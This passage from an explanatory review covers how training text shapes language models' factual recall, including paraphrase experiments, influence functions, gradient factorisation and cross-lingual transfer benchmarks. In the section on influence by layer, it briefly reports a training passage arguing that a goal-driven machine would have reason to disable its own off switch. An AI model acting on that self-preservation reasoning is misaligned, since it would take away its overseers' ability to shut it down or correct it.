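Two further results make it harder to trace a recalled fact to its source. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, the models correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even when each person had only one biography. When only some people had varied biographies, accuracy also improved for the rest. A text about one person can therefore affect whether a model recalls a fact about another, even if the text neither states that fact nor includes the other person's name.

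In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used versions of OLMo, an open language model, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. (This is not the Chang who led the fact-tracing study.) These versions were partway through pretraining and had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary text. The researchers continued pretraining with 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They included each passage once, ten times in the same words, or in ten different wordings, with 100 training steps between exposures.

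They then measured the log-probability of a missing phrase in 1,800 test sentences. A third of these came directly from the passages, a third reworded those sentences, and the rest required the model to combine several facts. Each exposure to a passage sharply raised the log-probability for all three types, and the model then gradually forgot. The rise was largest for the original sentences and smallest for the combined facts. When the training text was worded in varied ways, the gap between original and reworded sentences almost disappeared.

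Repeating the same words produced larger immediate gains than paraphrasing, even for reworded sentences, but the models generally forgot faster. By the end of the experiment, the gains were similar. Chang, Park and colleagues measured forgetting by estimating a constant $a$, such that the share of the gain that remains falls by $a\log(t_2/t_1)$ between steps $t_1$ and $t_2$. Paraphrases slowed forgetting only slightly, and not always. For reworded sentences, the constant was 0.25 after repetition and 0.23 after paraphrases in a model that had previously read 500 billion tokens, and 0.21 after both in a model that had read 1.5 trillion.

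The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model, whether the wording was repeated or varied. Training on more tokens beforehand made no such difference. So a larger model learns more from a text even when the test states the fact in other words. But it also learns more about the original sentences, and the reworded sentences kept the missing phrase unchanged and usually kept the names, as in the Astrobia tests. The result therefore does not show that a larger model relies less on shared words.

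### Why the two experiments differ

Paraphrases made a very large difference in one experiment and a small one in the other. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, offer an explanation based on batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. They found that paraphrasing helped at smaller batch sizes but helped less at larger ones. Chang, Park and colleagues used the large batches of ordinary pretraining for their main comparison.

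The tests also differed. Allen-Zhu and Li asked questions of models trained only on biographies before fine-tuning. Chang, Park and colleagues had models complete statements, and those models had already been trained on many kinds of text about many subjects. This broader training may be enough to make simple rewordings easy. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), pretrained models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters learned facts from repeated statements and still answered reworded questions accurately. They did worse on questions that required them to apply a fact or combine it with others, where varied training examples consistently helped but more repetition did not. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), which also fine-tuned a pretrained model, reports that accuracy on new facts rose with the number of paraphrases but began to level off at about three.

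### Reformulations and model size

Lee and colleagues also tested texts that differ from the original in more than wording. They took 36 documents that the models could not have seen, from computer science, law and medicine, and had another language model turn each into a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. They then continued pretraining OLMo-2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters on different mixtures of these texts, keeping the total number of tokens about each document the same.

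The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model under conditions close to ordinary pretraining. The first column of results gives the log-probability of a missing phrase from the original document, so a number closer to zero is better. The other two give accuracy on multiple-choice questions, one for stated facts and one for conclusions that combine them.

| Added training text | Exact phrase | Stated facts | Conclusions |
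|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | −10.00 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and reformulations | −9.56 | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Reformulations only | −11.99 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The model trained only on reformulations answered questions about the original documents best. Unsurprisingly, it was worse at reproducing their phrases than the three models trained on the originals. Lee and colleagues checked whether the reformulations had simply repeated the answers more often, and found that the answers appeared less often in the reformulations than in the originals or the paraphrases.

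The 1-billion-parameter model gained little from reformulations, but the 7-billion-parameter model benefited, and the benefit grew with size from there. This result does not depend on influence scores, and it is the most direct evidence that larger models make better use of text that shares fewer words with the original statement of a fact. Adding reformulations to paraphrases also improved multiple-choice accuracy on stated facts in five models from other families and generations, though only by 1 to 3 percentage points.

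These results do not isolate the effect of wording, however, because a blog post or textbook chapter also adds explanations and context. Larger models may benefit more from this extra content than from the change of words. Small models can also be worse at learning new facts, whatever the wording. In *New News* (2025), fine-tuned models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters remained well below the accuracy expected from the trend in larger models, even with as much computation as a 14-billion-parameter model. This weakness could partly explain why the advantage of reformulations grows with model size.

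A cleaner test would give models of different sizes the same facts from the start of pretraining, in identical words or in paraphrases, and compare their answers. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) released much of the material for such a test in *Hubble*. Their open models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, and the training text includes passages inserted up to 256 times. Other models in the collection were trained on paraphrases of the inserted text. The main experiment showed that models memorise a passage less well when the same number of copies appears in a larger corpus, so a comparison of model sizes would also have to keep the number of training tokens fixed.

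## How can text in another language or wording affect what a model recalls?

Training on one text changes weights that the model uses for every other text, so a Korean sentence can affect an English answer. This happens when the model processes the two texts in similar ways and needs similar corrections on both. Both conditions follow from the gradient of a single layer. Studies of language models' internals suggest that middle layers meet them most easily. Experiments with very small models suggest that whether two languages share a representation depends on the training data and is settled early in training.

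### The product of two gradients

A linear layer multiplies its input by a table of weights $W$. At one position in the query, let $a$ be the layer's input, a list of numbers, and $s = Wa$ its output. The error signal $d$ lists how fast the loss would rise as each number in $s$ increased slightly. The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies $a_j$ in the sum that gives $s_i$, so the loss changes with that weight at the rate $d_i a_j$. These rates form the outer product $d\,a^\top$, which is the layer's gradient.

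A position in a training text has its own input $a'$ and error signal $d'$. Leaving curvature aside, influence is the product of the two gradients, and it splits into two factors:

$$\sum_{i,j}(d_i a_j)(d'_i a'_j) = (a\cdot a')\,(d\cdot d')$$

One training step of size $\eta$ on the training text changes the layer's weights by $-\eta\, d' a'^\top$, which changes its output on the query by $-\eta\,(a\cdot a')\,d'$. The input similarity $a\cdot a'$ sets how strongly the correction carries over to the query, and the error similarity $d\cdot d'$ determines whether it helps there. If either is zero, the step has no effect on the query through this pair of positions. If the inputs are similar but the errors point in opposite directions, training on the text makes the answer less probable.

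The gradient of a text is a sum over its positions, so the influence of one text on another is the sum of the products for every pair of positions. A query of 10 tokens and a passage of 512 tokens have 5,120 pairs in each layer, including pairs that involve positions before the answer. Attention links the loss on "Warsaw" to the earlier position of "Curie", so that position has an error signal too. A text can therefore influence the answer by changing how the model processes the name.

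Curvature changes how the two similarities are measured. Grosse and colleagues start from an approximation in which the product becomes $(a^\top A^{-1}a')(d^\top S^{-1}d')$, where $A$ is EK-FAC's table for inputs and $S$ is its table for error signals. With damping and the corrected curvature, the score is no longer exactly a product of two similarities, but a text generally still needs both to score highly.

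### The output layer

The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a number, and the softmax function turns these numbers into a probability distribution $p$. If $y$ is the correct token, the error signal is $p$ with 1 subtracted at $y$. Multiplying the error signals of the query and the training text gives

$$d\cdot d' = p\cdot p' - p(y') - p'(y) + \mathbf{1}[y=y']$$

$p'$ and $y'$ belong to the training text, and $p(y')$ is the probability that the model gives to the training text's correct token when it is run on the query. The last term is 1 if the query and the training text have the same correct token and 0 otherwise.

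To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the correct token in both texts is "Warsaw", and the model gives it a probability of 0.2 each time and spreads the rest thinly over many tokens. The error similarity is then about 0.04 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 1 = 0.64. If the training text is instead Korean and its correct token is "바르샤바", all four terms are close to zero, so the Korean sentence has almost no effect through the output layer, however similar the inputs are.

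Training on the Korean sentence can even make the model less likely to recall "Warsaw" for the English query. If the model gives the English word "Warsaw" a probability of 0.1 in the Korean sentence, the error similarity is about −0.08. Training on the sentence teaches the model not to switch to English there, and some of that correction carries over to the English query.

An English paraphrase that keeps the same word for the answer doesn't have this problem. "The discoverer of polonium came into the world in Warsaw" can have the same error similarity as the literal sentence, 0.64, so the similarity of the inputs just before the answer is what matters. This fits the Astrobia tests, in which such rewordings kept their influence. If the paraphrase ends in "the Polish capital" instead, the correct token is different and the error similarity is again near zero. At this layer, the spelling of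 the answer matters more than the language. A German sentence that says someone was born in Berlin behaves like an English paraphrase, and so does a Korean sentence that gives a year in digits.

Error similarity also shrinks when the model has already learned the training text. If the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.99 in the training text and 0.2 in the query, the similarity falls to 0.008.

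### Middle layers

The error signal in a middle layer comes back through all the layers above it. Let $J$ record how each number at the output responds to each number in the middle layer. The middle layer's error signal is then $J^\top d$, where $d$ is the error at the output, and the error similarity of the two texts is

$$d^\top J\,J'^\top d'$$

Text in one language can have a large effect on recall in another, even when the errors at the output have nothing in common. Suppose the model has one internal pattern for the city of Warsaw, which its upper layers turn into "Warsaw" in an English text and "바르샤바" in a Korean one. Making either word more probable then requires strengthening that same pattern in the middle layer.

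As another example, if all inputs and error signals are scaled to length 1, an input similarity of 0.8 and an error similarity of 0.6 give a product of 0.48. If the model handles the two languages separately and both similarities are 0.1, the product is only 0.01. The product can also be small when the inputs are similar. A model that processes input in both languages similarly but produces their words through separate parts of the network might have an input similarity of 0.8 and an error similarity of 0.1, for a product of 0.08.

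Word order can also make the inputs less similar. The Turkish sentence "Marie Curie Varşova'da doğdu" and its Korean equivalent both put the verb last, so the model has to predict the city before it reads that the sentence is about a birth. In the English query, "was born in" comes before the city.

### Influence by layer

Grosse and colleagues' method treats layers as independent, so each influence score is a sum with one term per layer. This let them measure how much each layer contributed for 50 queries in their 52-billion-parameter model, using the 500 most influential passages for each query. On average, the lower, middle and upper layers contributed almost equally, but the split varied considerably between queries.

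| Kind of query | Layers with the most influence |
|---|---|
| Simple facts, including "water" and "inflation" | Upper |
| Famous quotations | Upper |
| Arithmetic and programming | Middle |
| Translation from English to Mandarin | Middle |
| Role-playing by an AI assistant | Mostly middle, with some lower and upper |

The 810-million-parameter model showed roughly the same patterns, less consistently.

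They also took the 10,000 passages with the highest overall influence scores and ranked them by the influence from only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. For the "inflation" query, the top passages for the lower and upper layers both named the Consumer Price Index. One was a report on US prices in July 2018, and the other explained how India measures retail inflation. The top passage for the middle layers described other economic indicators, such as the trade deficit and consumer confidence, and never mentioned the index. For a query about superintelligent AI, the top passage for the upper layers was about business organisations and shared the phrase "survive and thrive" with the answer. The top passage for the middle layers argued that a machine with a goal would have reason to disable its own off switch.

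These results fit the factorisation. The scores leave out the output layer, but the upper layers feed into it almost directly. The error signals in the upper layers should therefore be similar mainly when the correct words are the same. In the middle layers, a shared subject can be enough. But the middle-layer passage for "inflation" doesn't answer the question, so influence through the middle layers may often pass on a topic rather than a particular fact.

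If training text influences the recall of simple facts mostly through the upper layers, cross-lingual influence should be weaker for facts than for themes, except where the answer has the same spelling in both languages. Grosse and colleagues did not test this inference. Their layer results come from the highest-scoring passages for English queries, and for simple facts those passages often contain the answer word for word. Such passages would get much of their score from the upper layers in any case, while a Korean statement of the same fact might have a lower score that comes mostly from the middle layers. English passages did gain influence on the translated "water" query as the models grew, so cross-lingual influence on facts can't depend only on shared spelling. Breaking down the scores for the translated query by layer would test the inference directly.

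### Features shared between languages

Other researchers have looked for shared representations without calculating influence. They train a separate network to break a model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with one concept, such as smallness. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in different languages. Each time, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

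The researchers also compared two models of different sizes. They recorded which features were active on paragraphs and on their translations, then divided the number active on both by the number active on either. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. The increase over the smaller model was especially large for pairs of languages with different alphabets, such as English and Chinese, where shared words can help least.

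This is consistent with cross-lingual influence growing with model size, but two models are a small sample. Feature overlap also mainly shows similar inputs rather than similar errors. However, one intervention suggests that later layers use the shared features in the same way across languages. The researchers replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. They had to make the new features about six times as active as normal to get this effect.

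Anthropic takes these findings to suggest that Claude can learn something in one language and use it in another. The experiments don't test this, because words for "small" and "large" are common in every language Claude has learned, and it could have learned the relation between them separately in each.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models so that they could vary the mixture of languages. The main models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. They learned from English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese text, and English made up between 20% and 90% of it. For each feature, the researchers calculated the share $p_l$ of its active passages that were in language $l$, and turned these shares into a score between 0 and 1:

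$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1. For every mixture, scores were highest in the middle layers and lower near the input and output. The same pattern appeared in a model trained without any English, so English isn't necessary for linking the other languages.

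A 4-layer model with about 69 million parameters did not show this pattern. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum size for the pattern to emerge. But the smaller model also learned from simple stories instead of web text, and a four-layer network has few middle layers.

These 12-layer models share features across languages, but the smallest model in the translated-query experiment showed almost no cross-lingual influence, even though it was more than four times their size. It may have been poor at Korean and Turkish, or it may have represented the languages similarly as inputs but needed different corrections to produce words in each.

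A model can represent an answer in a form common to several languages and still fail to express it in one of them. Harrasse and colleagues were able to switch the models' output from one language to another by changing a small set of features in the last layers. They attribute part of the models' worse performance outside English to late-layer features that were only weakly active. Arabic had a further disadvantage because its words often split into small fragments that the first layers had to reassemble.

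How many features languages share also depends on the model family. According to *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the shared fraction rises steadily with depth in Qwen models, while in Gemma models it is already about 90% before any special training of the analysis network. Researchers who compare a small model from one family with a large model from another could therefore mistake a difference between families for an effect of size. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) found that languages shared features for toxic language particularly in the middle layers, and that some pairs of languages shared more than others.

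### How training brings languages together or keeps them apart

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, tested what makes a model represent two languages alike and whether this affects recall. They trained many small models from scratch, most with about 2 million parameters, on facts about the city or year in which invented people were born or died. They expressed each fact with several sentence templates, which were random strings of tokens divided into two "languages". By default, the two languages shared tokens only in names, cities and years.

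Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. For each fact that appeared in only one, the researchers held back at least one template in that language. They then tested whether a model could recall the fact in an unseen template of the same language and in the other language. Accuracy within a language consistently exceeded 99%, while accuracy across languages ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the training data. One model recalled years perfectly across languages but not cities.

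The held-back template is a paraphrase, so these models handled new wording almost perfectly but often failed in a new language. Yet the two languages were just two groups of templates, with no grammar of their own. A translation differed from a paraphrase only in which templates had appeared together for the same facts. This suggests that translation and paraphrase differ in degree more than in kind. A model might also separate two styles of English, such as legal and everyday writing, if few facts appeared in both.

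City names were spelled the same in both languages, so the correct token was the same. According to the factorisation, the error similarity at the output layer should therefore have been high whenever the model still had something to learn. Some models failed anyway, probably because they represented the words before the answer differently in each language.

Blum and colleagues measured this separation with a language unification score. If $X$ is the set of a model's representations of a fact in one language and $Y$ the set in the other, the score is the average over facts of

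$$\frac{\text{sim}(X,Y)}{\text{sim}(X,X)}$$

where sim is the average cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A score near 1 means that a translation is about as similar to a sentence as a rewording in the same language is. Across training runs, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with cross-lingual accuracy when the researchers calculated it from activations, and 0.94 when they calculated it from gradients.

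The gradient result links influence to recall, because in these models, statements of a fact in two languages had similar gradients when facts also transferred between the languages. The correlation alone doesn't show that one causes the other, since having more facts in both languages tended to increase both gradient similarity and transfer. The similarity score also came from facts the models had seen in both languages, not from those they had to transfer.

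Changing the data gave stronger evidence about causes. Languages tended to stay separate when knowing the language helped to guess the answer, which Blum and colleagues call informativeness. For example, the language helps if Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often. They added the same new facts to a dataset in two ways, either making every city and year equally common in both languages or increasing the existing differences. Cross-lingual accuracy was consistently worst with the increased differences, and it improved with balanced data even when no fact appeared in both languages.

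Languages also stayed separate when they were easy to tell apart, a property the researchers call extractability. They compared two models that read one character at a time, using sentences that differed only in case. Recall across languages was better when both languages used lower case than when one used capitals. Increasing the number of templates also helped substantially, but ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not.

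The separation began early, around checkpoint 564 in a paper that shows some models as late as checkpoint 40,000. At that point, the models that later transferred poorly went through a phase in which sentences resembled each other by language more than by content. Blum and colleagues argue that language is a useful clue before a model has learned individual facts, so a model that can easily detect the language learns to rely on it first. Influence scores could not reveal this phase because they use only the finished weights.

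Models with a tenth or ten times as many parameters gave similar results. The largest had only about 20 million parameters, so this doesn't contradict the increase that Anthropic found between much larger models. At least at this scale, adding parameters doesn't make models connect languages that are kept separate in the training data.

The experiments leave out answers that are spelled differently in the two languages, though the factorisation suggests these are harder. Blum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in four open models with about 3 to 7 billion parameters. The more vocabulary a language shared with English, the more consistent the models' answers were between the two, with an average correlation of 0.69. But when the source language was Chinese or Japanese, shared vocabulary explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. Consistent answers are also weak evidence of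 transfer, because a model may have learned the same fact separately from text in each language.

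## Can a model recall in one language a fact it learned only in another?

A model can sometimes recall a fact in a language it never read that fact in, but much less often than when it has. The most controlled evidence comes from a small English model that researchers trained further on Persian text, after removing the subjects of the test questions from it. Among larger models, transfer improves with size at first and then levels off. These results conflict less than they seem to with the finding that cross-lingual influence grows with model size, partly because the Persian model was smaller than any model in the influence experiment.

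### Why withhold a fact?

Matching answers in two languages are weak evidence of transfer, because the model may have learned the fact separately in each, especially if the fact is famous. A test of transfer therefore needs facts that were missing from the model's training text in the language of the question. Researchers can remove the facts from one language's training text, but then they have to train the models themselves, which usually means small models. Or they can pick facts that people seem to have written about in only one language. That works for any model, including commercial ones, but researchers have to guess what was in the training text.

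### Removing facts from Persian text

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, took a 572-million-parameter model trained on about 187 billion tokens of English text and code, and trained it further on up to 60.5 billion tokens of Persian web text. They mixed in some of the original data so that the model would forget less of its English. The two languages use different scripts and have almost no vocabulary in common, so shared spelling could not help.

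The test covered 500 facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, with 25 facts for each of 20 relations. Oji and colleagues made several versions of the Persian text to withhold these facts. The mildest removed only sentences that named both the subject and the object of a fact, such as Einstein and Princeton, or 0.6% of the text. The strictest removed every sentence that named the subject, or 8.5%. Another version replaced those sentences with neutral ones that kept the name but gave no relevant facts. Because losing that much text might itself harm a model, they also made a control version by removing a similar amount of text, chosen at random from sentences that mentioned none of the subjects or objects.

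For each fact, the model had to choose between the correct answer and four wrong ones. Oji and colleagues put each candidate into five Persian sentences and took the one with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. The hard distractors were wrong answers that resembled the right one, such as other large Iranian cities when the question was where an Iranian was born. The random distractors were answers to other questions about the same relation, so a model could often pick out the Iranian city by recognising an Iranian name.

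The table shows accuracy in Persian. A fact counts as known in English if the same model chose the right answer in English.

| Persian training text | All facts, hard | Known in English, hard | Not known in English, hard | Known in English, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% | 33.7% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% | 70.7% |
| Random sentences removed | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% | 70.4% |
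| Sentences with subject and object removed | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% | 61.7% |
| All sentences with subject removed | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% | 49.9% |
| Sentences with subject replaced | 28.0% | 35.6% | 19.7% | 41.4% |

Removing random sentences made almost no difference, so the fall from 59.7% to 39.9% came from losing text about the subjects.

Removing only the sentences that named both subject and object was not enough to withhold a fact. The resulting model still chose correctly for 30.1% of the facts it did not know in English, compared with 24.1% for the English-only model. It can hardly have transferred those facts from English. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model could still learn facts spread across sentences, as when an article names Einstein in one sentence and Princeton in the next. Studies that delete only the sentences stating a fact will therefore tend to overestimate transfer.

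With every mention of the subject removed from the Persian training text, the model did 15.5 percentage points better on facts it knew in English than on the others. Some facts are easier to guess in any language, which could also produce such a gap. Oji and colleagues argue against this explanation because the gap was only 3.4 points in the English-only model. But that model had never learned Persian, so it could hardly have benefited from easier questions. A model trained only on the filtered Persian text would have been a better control, but they did not include one among the seven models they compared.

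### Is transfer "very limited"?

Oji and colleagues describe fact transfer as "very limited", but whether this is fair depends on the comparison. If the English-only model's 27.5% is the score expected from guessing, training on Persian text without the subjects added 12.4 points on facts known in English, and training on the complete text added 32.2. Nearly two fifths of the improvement therefore remained when the model had seen no Persian text about the subject.

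Transfer looks smaller as a share of what the model knew. Guessing missed 72.5% of the known facts. The model trained without the subjects recovered about 17% of these, compared with 44% for the model trained on the complete text. Most facts did not transfer, so "limited" is accurate, but "very limited" understates how much of the attainable improvement came from English. The estimate is imprecise because only 258 facts counted as known in English. A rough 95% interval for the 12.4-point gain runs from 4 to 20 points.

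However, Oji and colleagues also credit transfer with "the majority of performance" for subjects with between 100,000 and 1 million Persian mentions. Accuracy on these subjects was 49% without those mentions and 73% with them. This comparison counts lucky guesses as transfer, though. Transfer supplied slightly less than half of the accuracy above the guessing level of 27.5%.

Random guessing among five options is right 20% of the time. At that rate, nearly a quarter of the facts that counted as known in English would have been lucky guesses. The model hadn't learned those facts and so couldn't transfer them, which makes transfer look weaker than it was. However, the filter matched Persian spellings, so names written in Latin letters could have remained on Persian pages, which could make transfer look stronger than it was.

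The strictest version withheld the subjects' Persian names as well as the facts. Without any Persian sentence about Einstein, the model had to connect the Persian spelling of his name to the English one with no examples. The version with neutral sentences restored the names, but accuracy fell further. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shallow Persian idea of each subject, unconnected to its English knowledge, or that repeated text harmed it. There were only 100 neutral sentences for each type of subject, and a typical subject had at least 35,000 Persian mentions, so each sentence would have appeared about 350 times with the same name. When the test used questions instead of statements, the version with neutral sentences did slightly better than the one without names, so it is unclear how much a model gains from knowing only the name.

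These models were also poor at recalling facts in general. A model of the same size trained only on Persian, including all the text about the subjects, chose correctly 35.0% of the time, only 2.6 points better than the bilingual model trained without any Persian sentences naming them. Results varied by relation. Accuracy at matching capitals to countries fell from 96% to 48% when the subjects were missing from the training text, but no model did much better than guessing on where people died, even with the complete text.

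### How often the subject appears in English

Transfer was more common for subjects that appeared often in the English text. With all Persian mentions removed, the model did about as well as guessing on subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions and scored 46% to 51% on those with 100,000 to 10 million. Even for subjects with 1 million to 10 million English mentions, accuracy was 51% without Persian text about them and 82% with it. Oji and colleagues compared subjects that already differed in frequency and did not vary the frequency of any one subject, so other differences between famous and obscure subjects may explain part of the trend.

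They report a related gap between general facts, such as those about Einstein, and facts about people and things from the Persian-speaking world. Among facts known in English, accuracy was 41.5% for general facts and 25.0% for Persian-related ones. Persian-related subjects had a median of 284 mentions in the English text, compared with 196,000 for general subjects.

The second percentage is very weak evidence. The model was right in English on 24 of the 114 Persian-related facts (21.1%), so the 25.0% is 6 out of 24, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 45%. Random choice would also give almost exactly 21.1% accuracy in English, so the model probably knew few of these facts in English, and they are little evidence of whether it could have transferred them. With random distractors, the percentage was higher for the Persian-related group, at 55.2% against 48.7%, because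 a Persian name often reveals the answer.

### Facts from a single Wikipedia

In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that large models were unlikely to have read in more than one language. They compared the July 2023 versions of Wikipedia in 12 languages and sampled articles that existed in only one of them and had at least 100 views that year. One such article, in German, was about Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt in German. They had Gemini, Google's family of models, write a question and answer from the opening sentences of each article. Human annotators then checked these, discarded questions that tested general knowledge and corrected the translations. This left 384 questions, each in all 12 languages.

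The benchmark has two scores. Overall success is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly in both the source language and the language of the test. The transfer score counts only the questions that the model got right in the source language:

$$\text{transfer}=\frac{\text{right in both languages}}{\text{right in the source language}}$$

Overall success is therefore the transfer score multiplied by accuracy in the source language. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 41.6% overall and 65.0% for transfer, so its accuracy in the source language must have been about 64%. The open model Qwen 2.5, with 7 billion parameters, scored only 2.8% overall and 23.5% for transfer. This implies that its accuracy in the source language was only about 12%, so most of its failures were on questions it also got wrong in that language.

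The method's weakness is that it assumes a missing Wikipedia article means missing training text. English news sites may well have mentioned a German voice actor. Goldman and colleagues repeated the test with popular articles missing from at least one Wikipedia and found the same ranking of models. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show what text the models were trained on. The benchmark is also public, and newer models may have trained on it or on articles that people have translated since 2023.

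Scores were much higher between languages with the same script. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese facts asked about in Japanese to 100% for German facts asked about in Indonesian. German and Indonesian are unrelated, but both use the Latin alphabet. Transfer also differed by direction, averaging 78.6% from Hindi into other languages and 59.6% from other languages into Hindi.

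In many of the failures, the model had stored the fact but did not retrieve it. When Goldman and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash which language the fact came from, its transfer score rose from 62.3% to 70.0%. Adding the title of the source article raised the score to 75.8%. Including the article's text, still in the source language, raised it to 96.0%. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Where's Waldo?* that leading commercial models used a fact in a supplied document about equally well whichever language the question was in.

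In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) recovered some of the missing answers without such hints. They asked models to consider where a fact came from, choose a language and work out the answer in it. This raised accuracy on ECLeKTic questions asked in languages other than the source language by 15 points, compared with 6 points when the models reasoned in the language of the question. A model that answers a direct question wrongly may therefore still have learned the fact.

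### Does transfer improve with size?

In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to about 72 billion parameters. The transfer score rose rapidly up to 14 billion parameters, then by only about 7 more points over a fivefold increase in size. Oji and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that larger models recall more facts overall but don't transfer them substantially better, which matches its introduction but not these detailed results. The Persian model, at 0.57 billion parameters, would be near the bottom of the tested range, where added size helped most.

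The transfer score can also rise when transfer has not improved. Suppose a model answers correctly half the time, at random, in every language. When it answers correctly in the source language, it fails half the time in the other, so its transfer score is 50%. If it became more reliable in every language, its score would rise even though the relation between the languages had not changed.

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, tried to correct for this. They asked each question ten times in each language. For question $i$, let $s_i$ be the share of correct answers in the source language and $t_i$ the average share in the others. Their hardness-adjusted transfer (HAT) score is the slope $m$ that minimises

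$$\sum_i (t_i-m\,s_i)^2$$

The model in the example would have a HAT score of 1, or 100%. Results for 20 model configurations were published in June 2026, and some of them appear below.

| Model | Accuracy outside source language | Transfer score | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 4.6% | 32.1% | 48.2% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 9.6% | 45.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 15.2% | 56.2% | 64.1% |
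| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 19.8% | 58.8% | 63.8% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 18.0% | 53.5% | 80.1% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 25.4% | 61.0% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2% | 67.0% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 52.3% | 68.0% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5% | 78.0% | 84.6% |

In the Gemma 3 family, the adjusted score rose with model size up to 12 billion parameters and then stopped rising. The transfer score in Qwen 2.5 similarly almost stopped rising. The smallest Gemma model's 95% interval, 35% to 61%, overlaps with the largest model's, so this family alone does not establish the trend. But the largest model also scored higher than the smallest in the three other families with published sizes. The difference was small for GPT-OSS, whose 20-billion-parameter model scored far above a Gemma model of similar size. How developers train a model seems to matter at least as much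 as its size.

Reasoning before answering raised Gemini 3 Flash's adjusted score by about 10 points. About 95% of that reasoning was in English, even when the question was not, so these scores partly reflect the model's ability to reach a fact by reasoning. The influence experiment measured only how probable a fixed completion was, without letting the model reason first.

The difference between scripts remained after the adjustment. Across all the models, the average was 79.1% for languages with the same script as the source and 61.7% for the others. Bajpai and colleagues found no advantage for a shared script on two benchmarks that rely more on reasoning, perhaps because those questions don't require a model to match names across scripts.

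Scores from different benchmarks can't be compared directly. On *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), another test of transfer, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 0.747, about three times its ECLeKTic transfer score.

### Can post-training narrow the gap?

Models often fail to express facts they have stored, so further training might help them express those facts without teaching the facts again. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 58,807 multiple-choice questions, each in 12 languages, including Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. It used two models with about 7 billion parameters: OLMo 2, trained mostly on English, and Qwen 2.5, which is more multilingual.

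They compared four methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains on the correct answers in each language separately. DCO makes the model's preferences among answers more alike across languages. CM-Align uses the model's behaviour in English to guide its behaviour in other languages. The fourth was their own variant of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates several answers and learns from those with higher rewards. Their variant rewarded each correct answer and added a bonus when the model got a fact right in all 12 languages.

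The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on a separate test in which the models had to produce the answer themselves. "New" languages are those the post-training did not include.

| Method | OLMo 2, trained languages | OLMo 2, new languages | Qwen 2.5, trained languages | Qwen 2.5, new languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 24.6% | 13.3% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +1.3 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
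| DCO | +6.3 | +4.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +11.8 | +8.9 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| GRPO variant | +8.4 | +5.9 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

The best method depended on the model. Using English as a guide worked well for OLMo 2, while the GRPO variant worked best for Qwen 2.5. DCO improved consistency on the multiple-choice questions the most, but even with it, OLMo 2 answered only 6.4% of them correctly in all 12 languages, and Qwen 2.5 only 11.8%.

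The training improved recall in most languages but did not clearly narrow the gaps between them. Von Rad and colleagues report that their GRPO variant reduced the spread in OLMo 2, since accuracy rose by 162% in Arabic and 107% in Japanese but only 17% in English. These are relative changes from very different starting points. In percentage points, Arabic gained 12.8 and English about 10.7, so the gap between them narrowed slightly. Japanese gained 8.7 and Chinese 5.4, so both fell further behind English.

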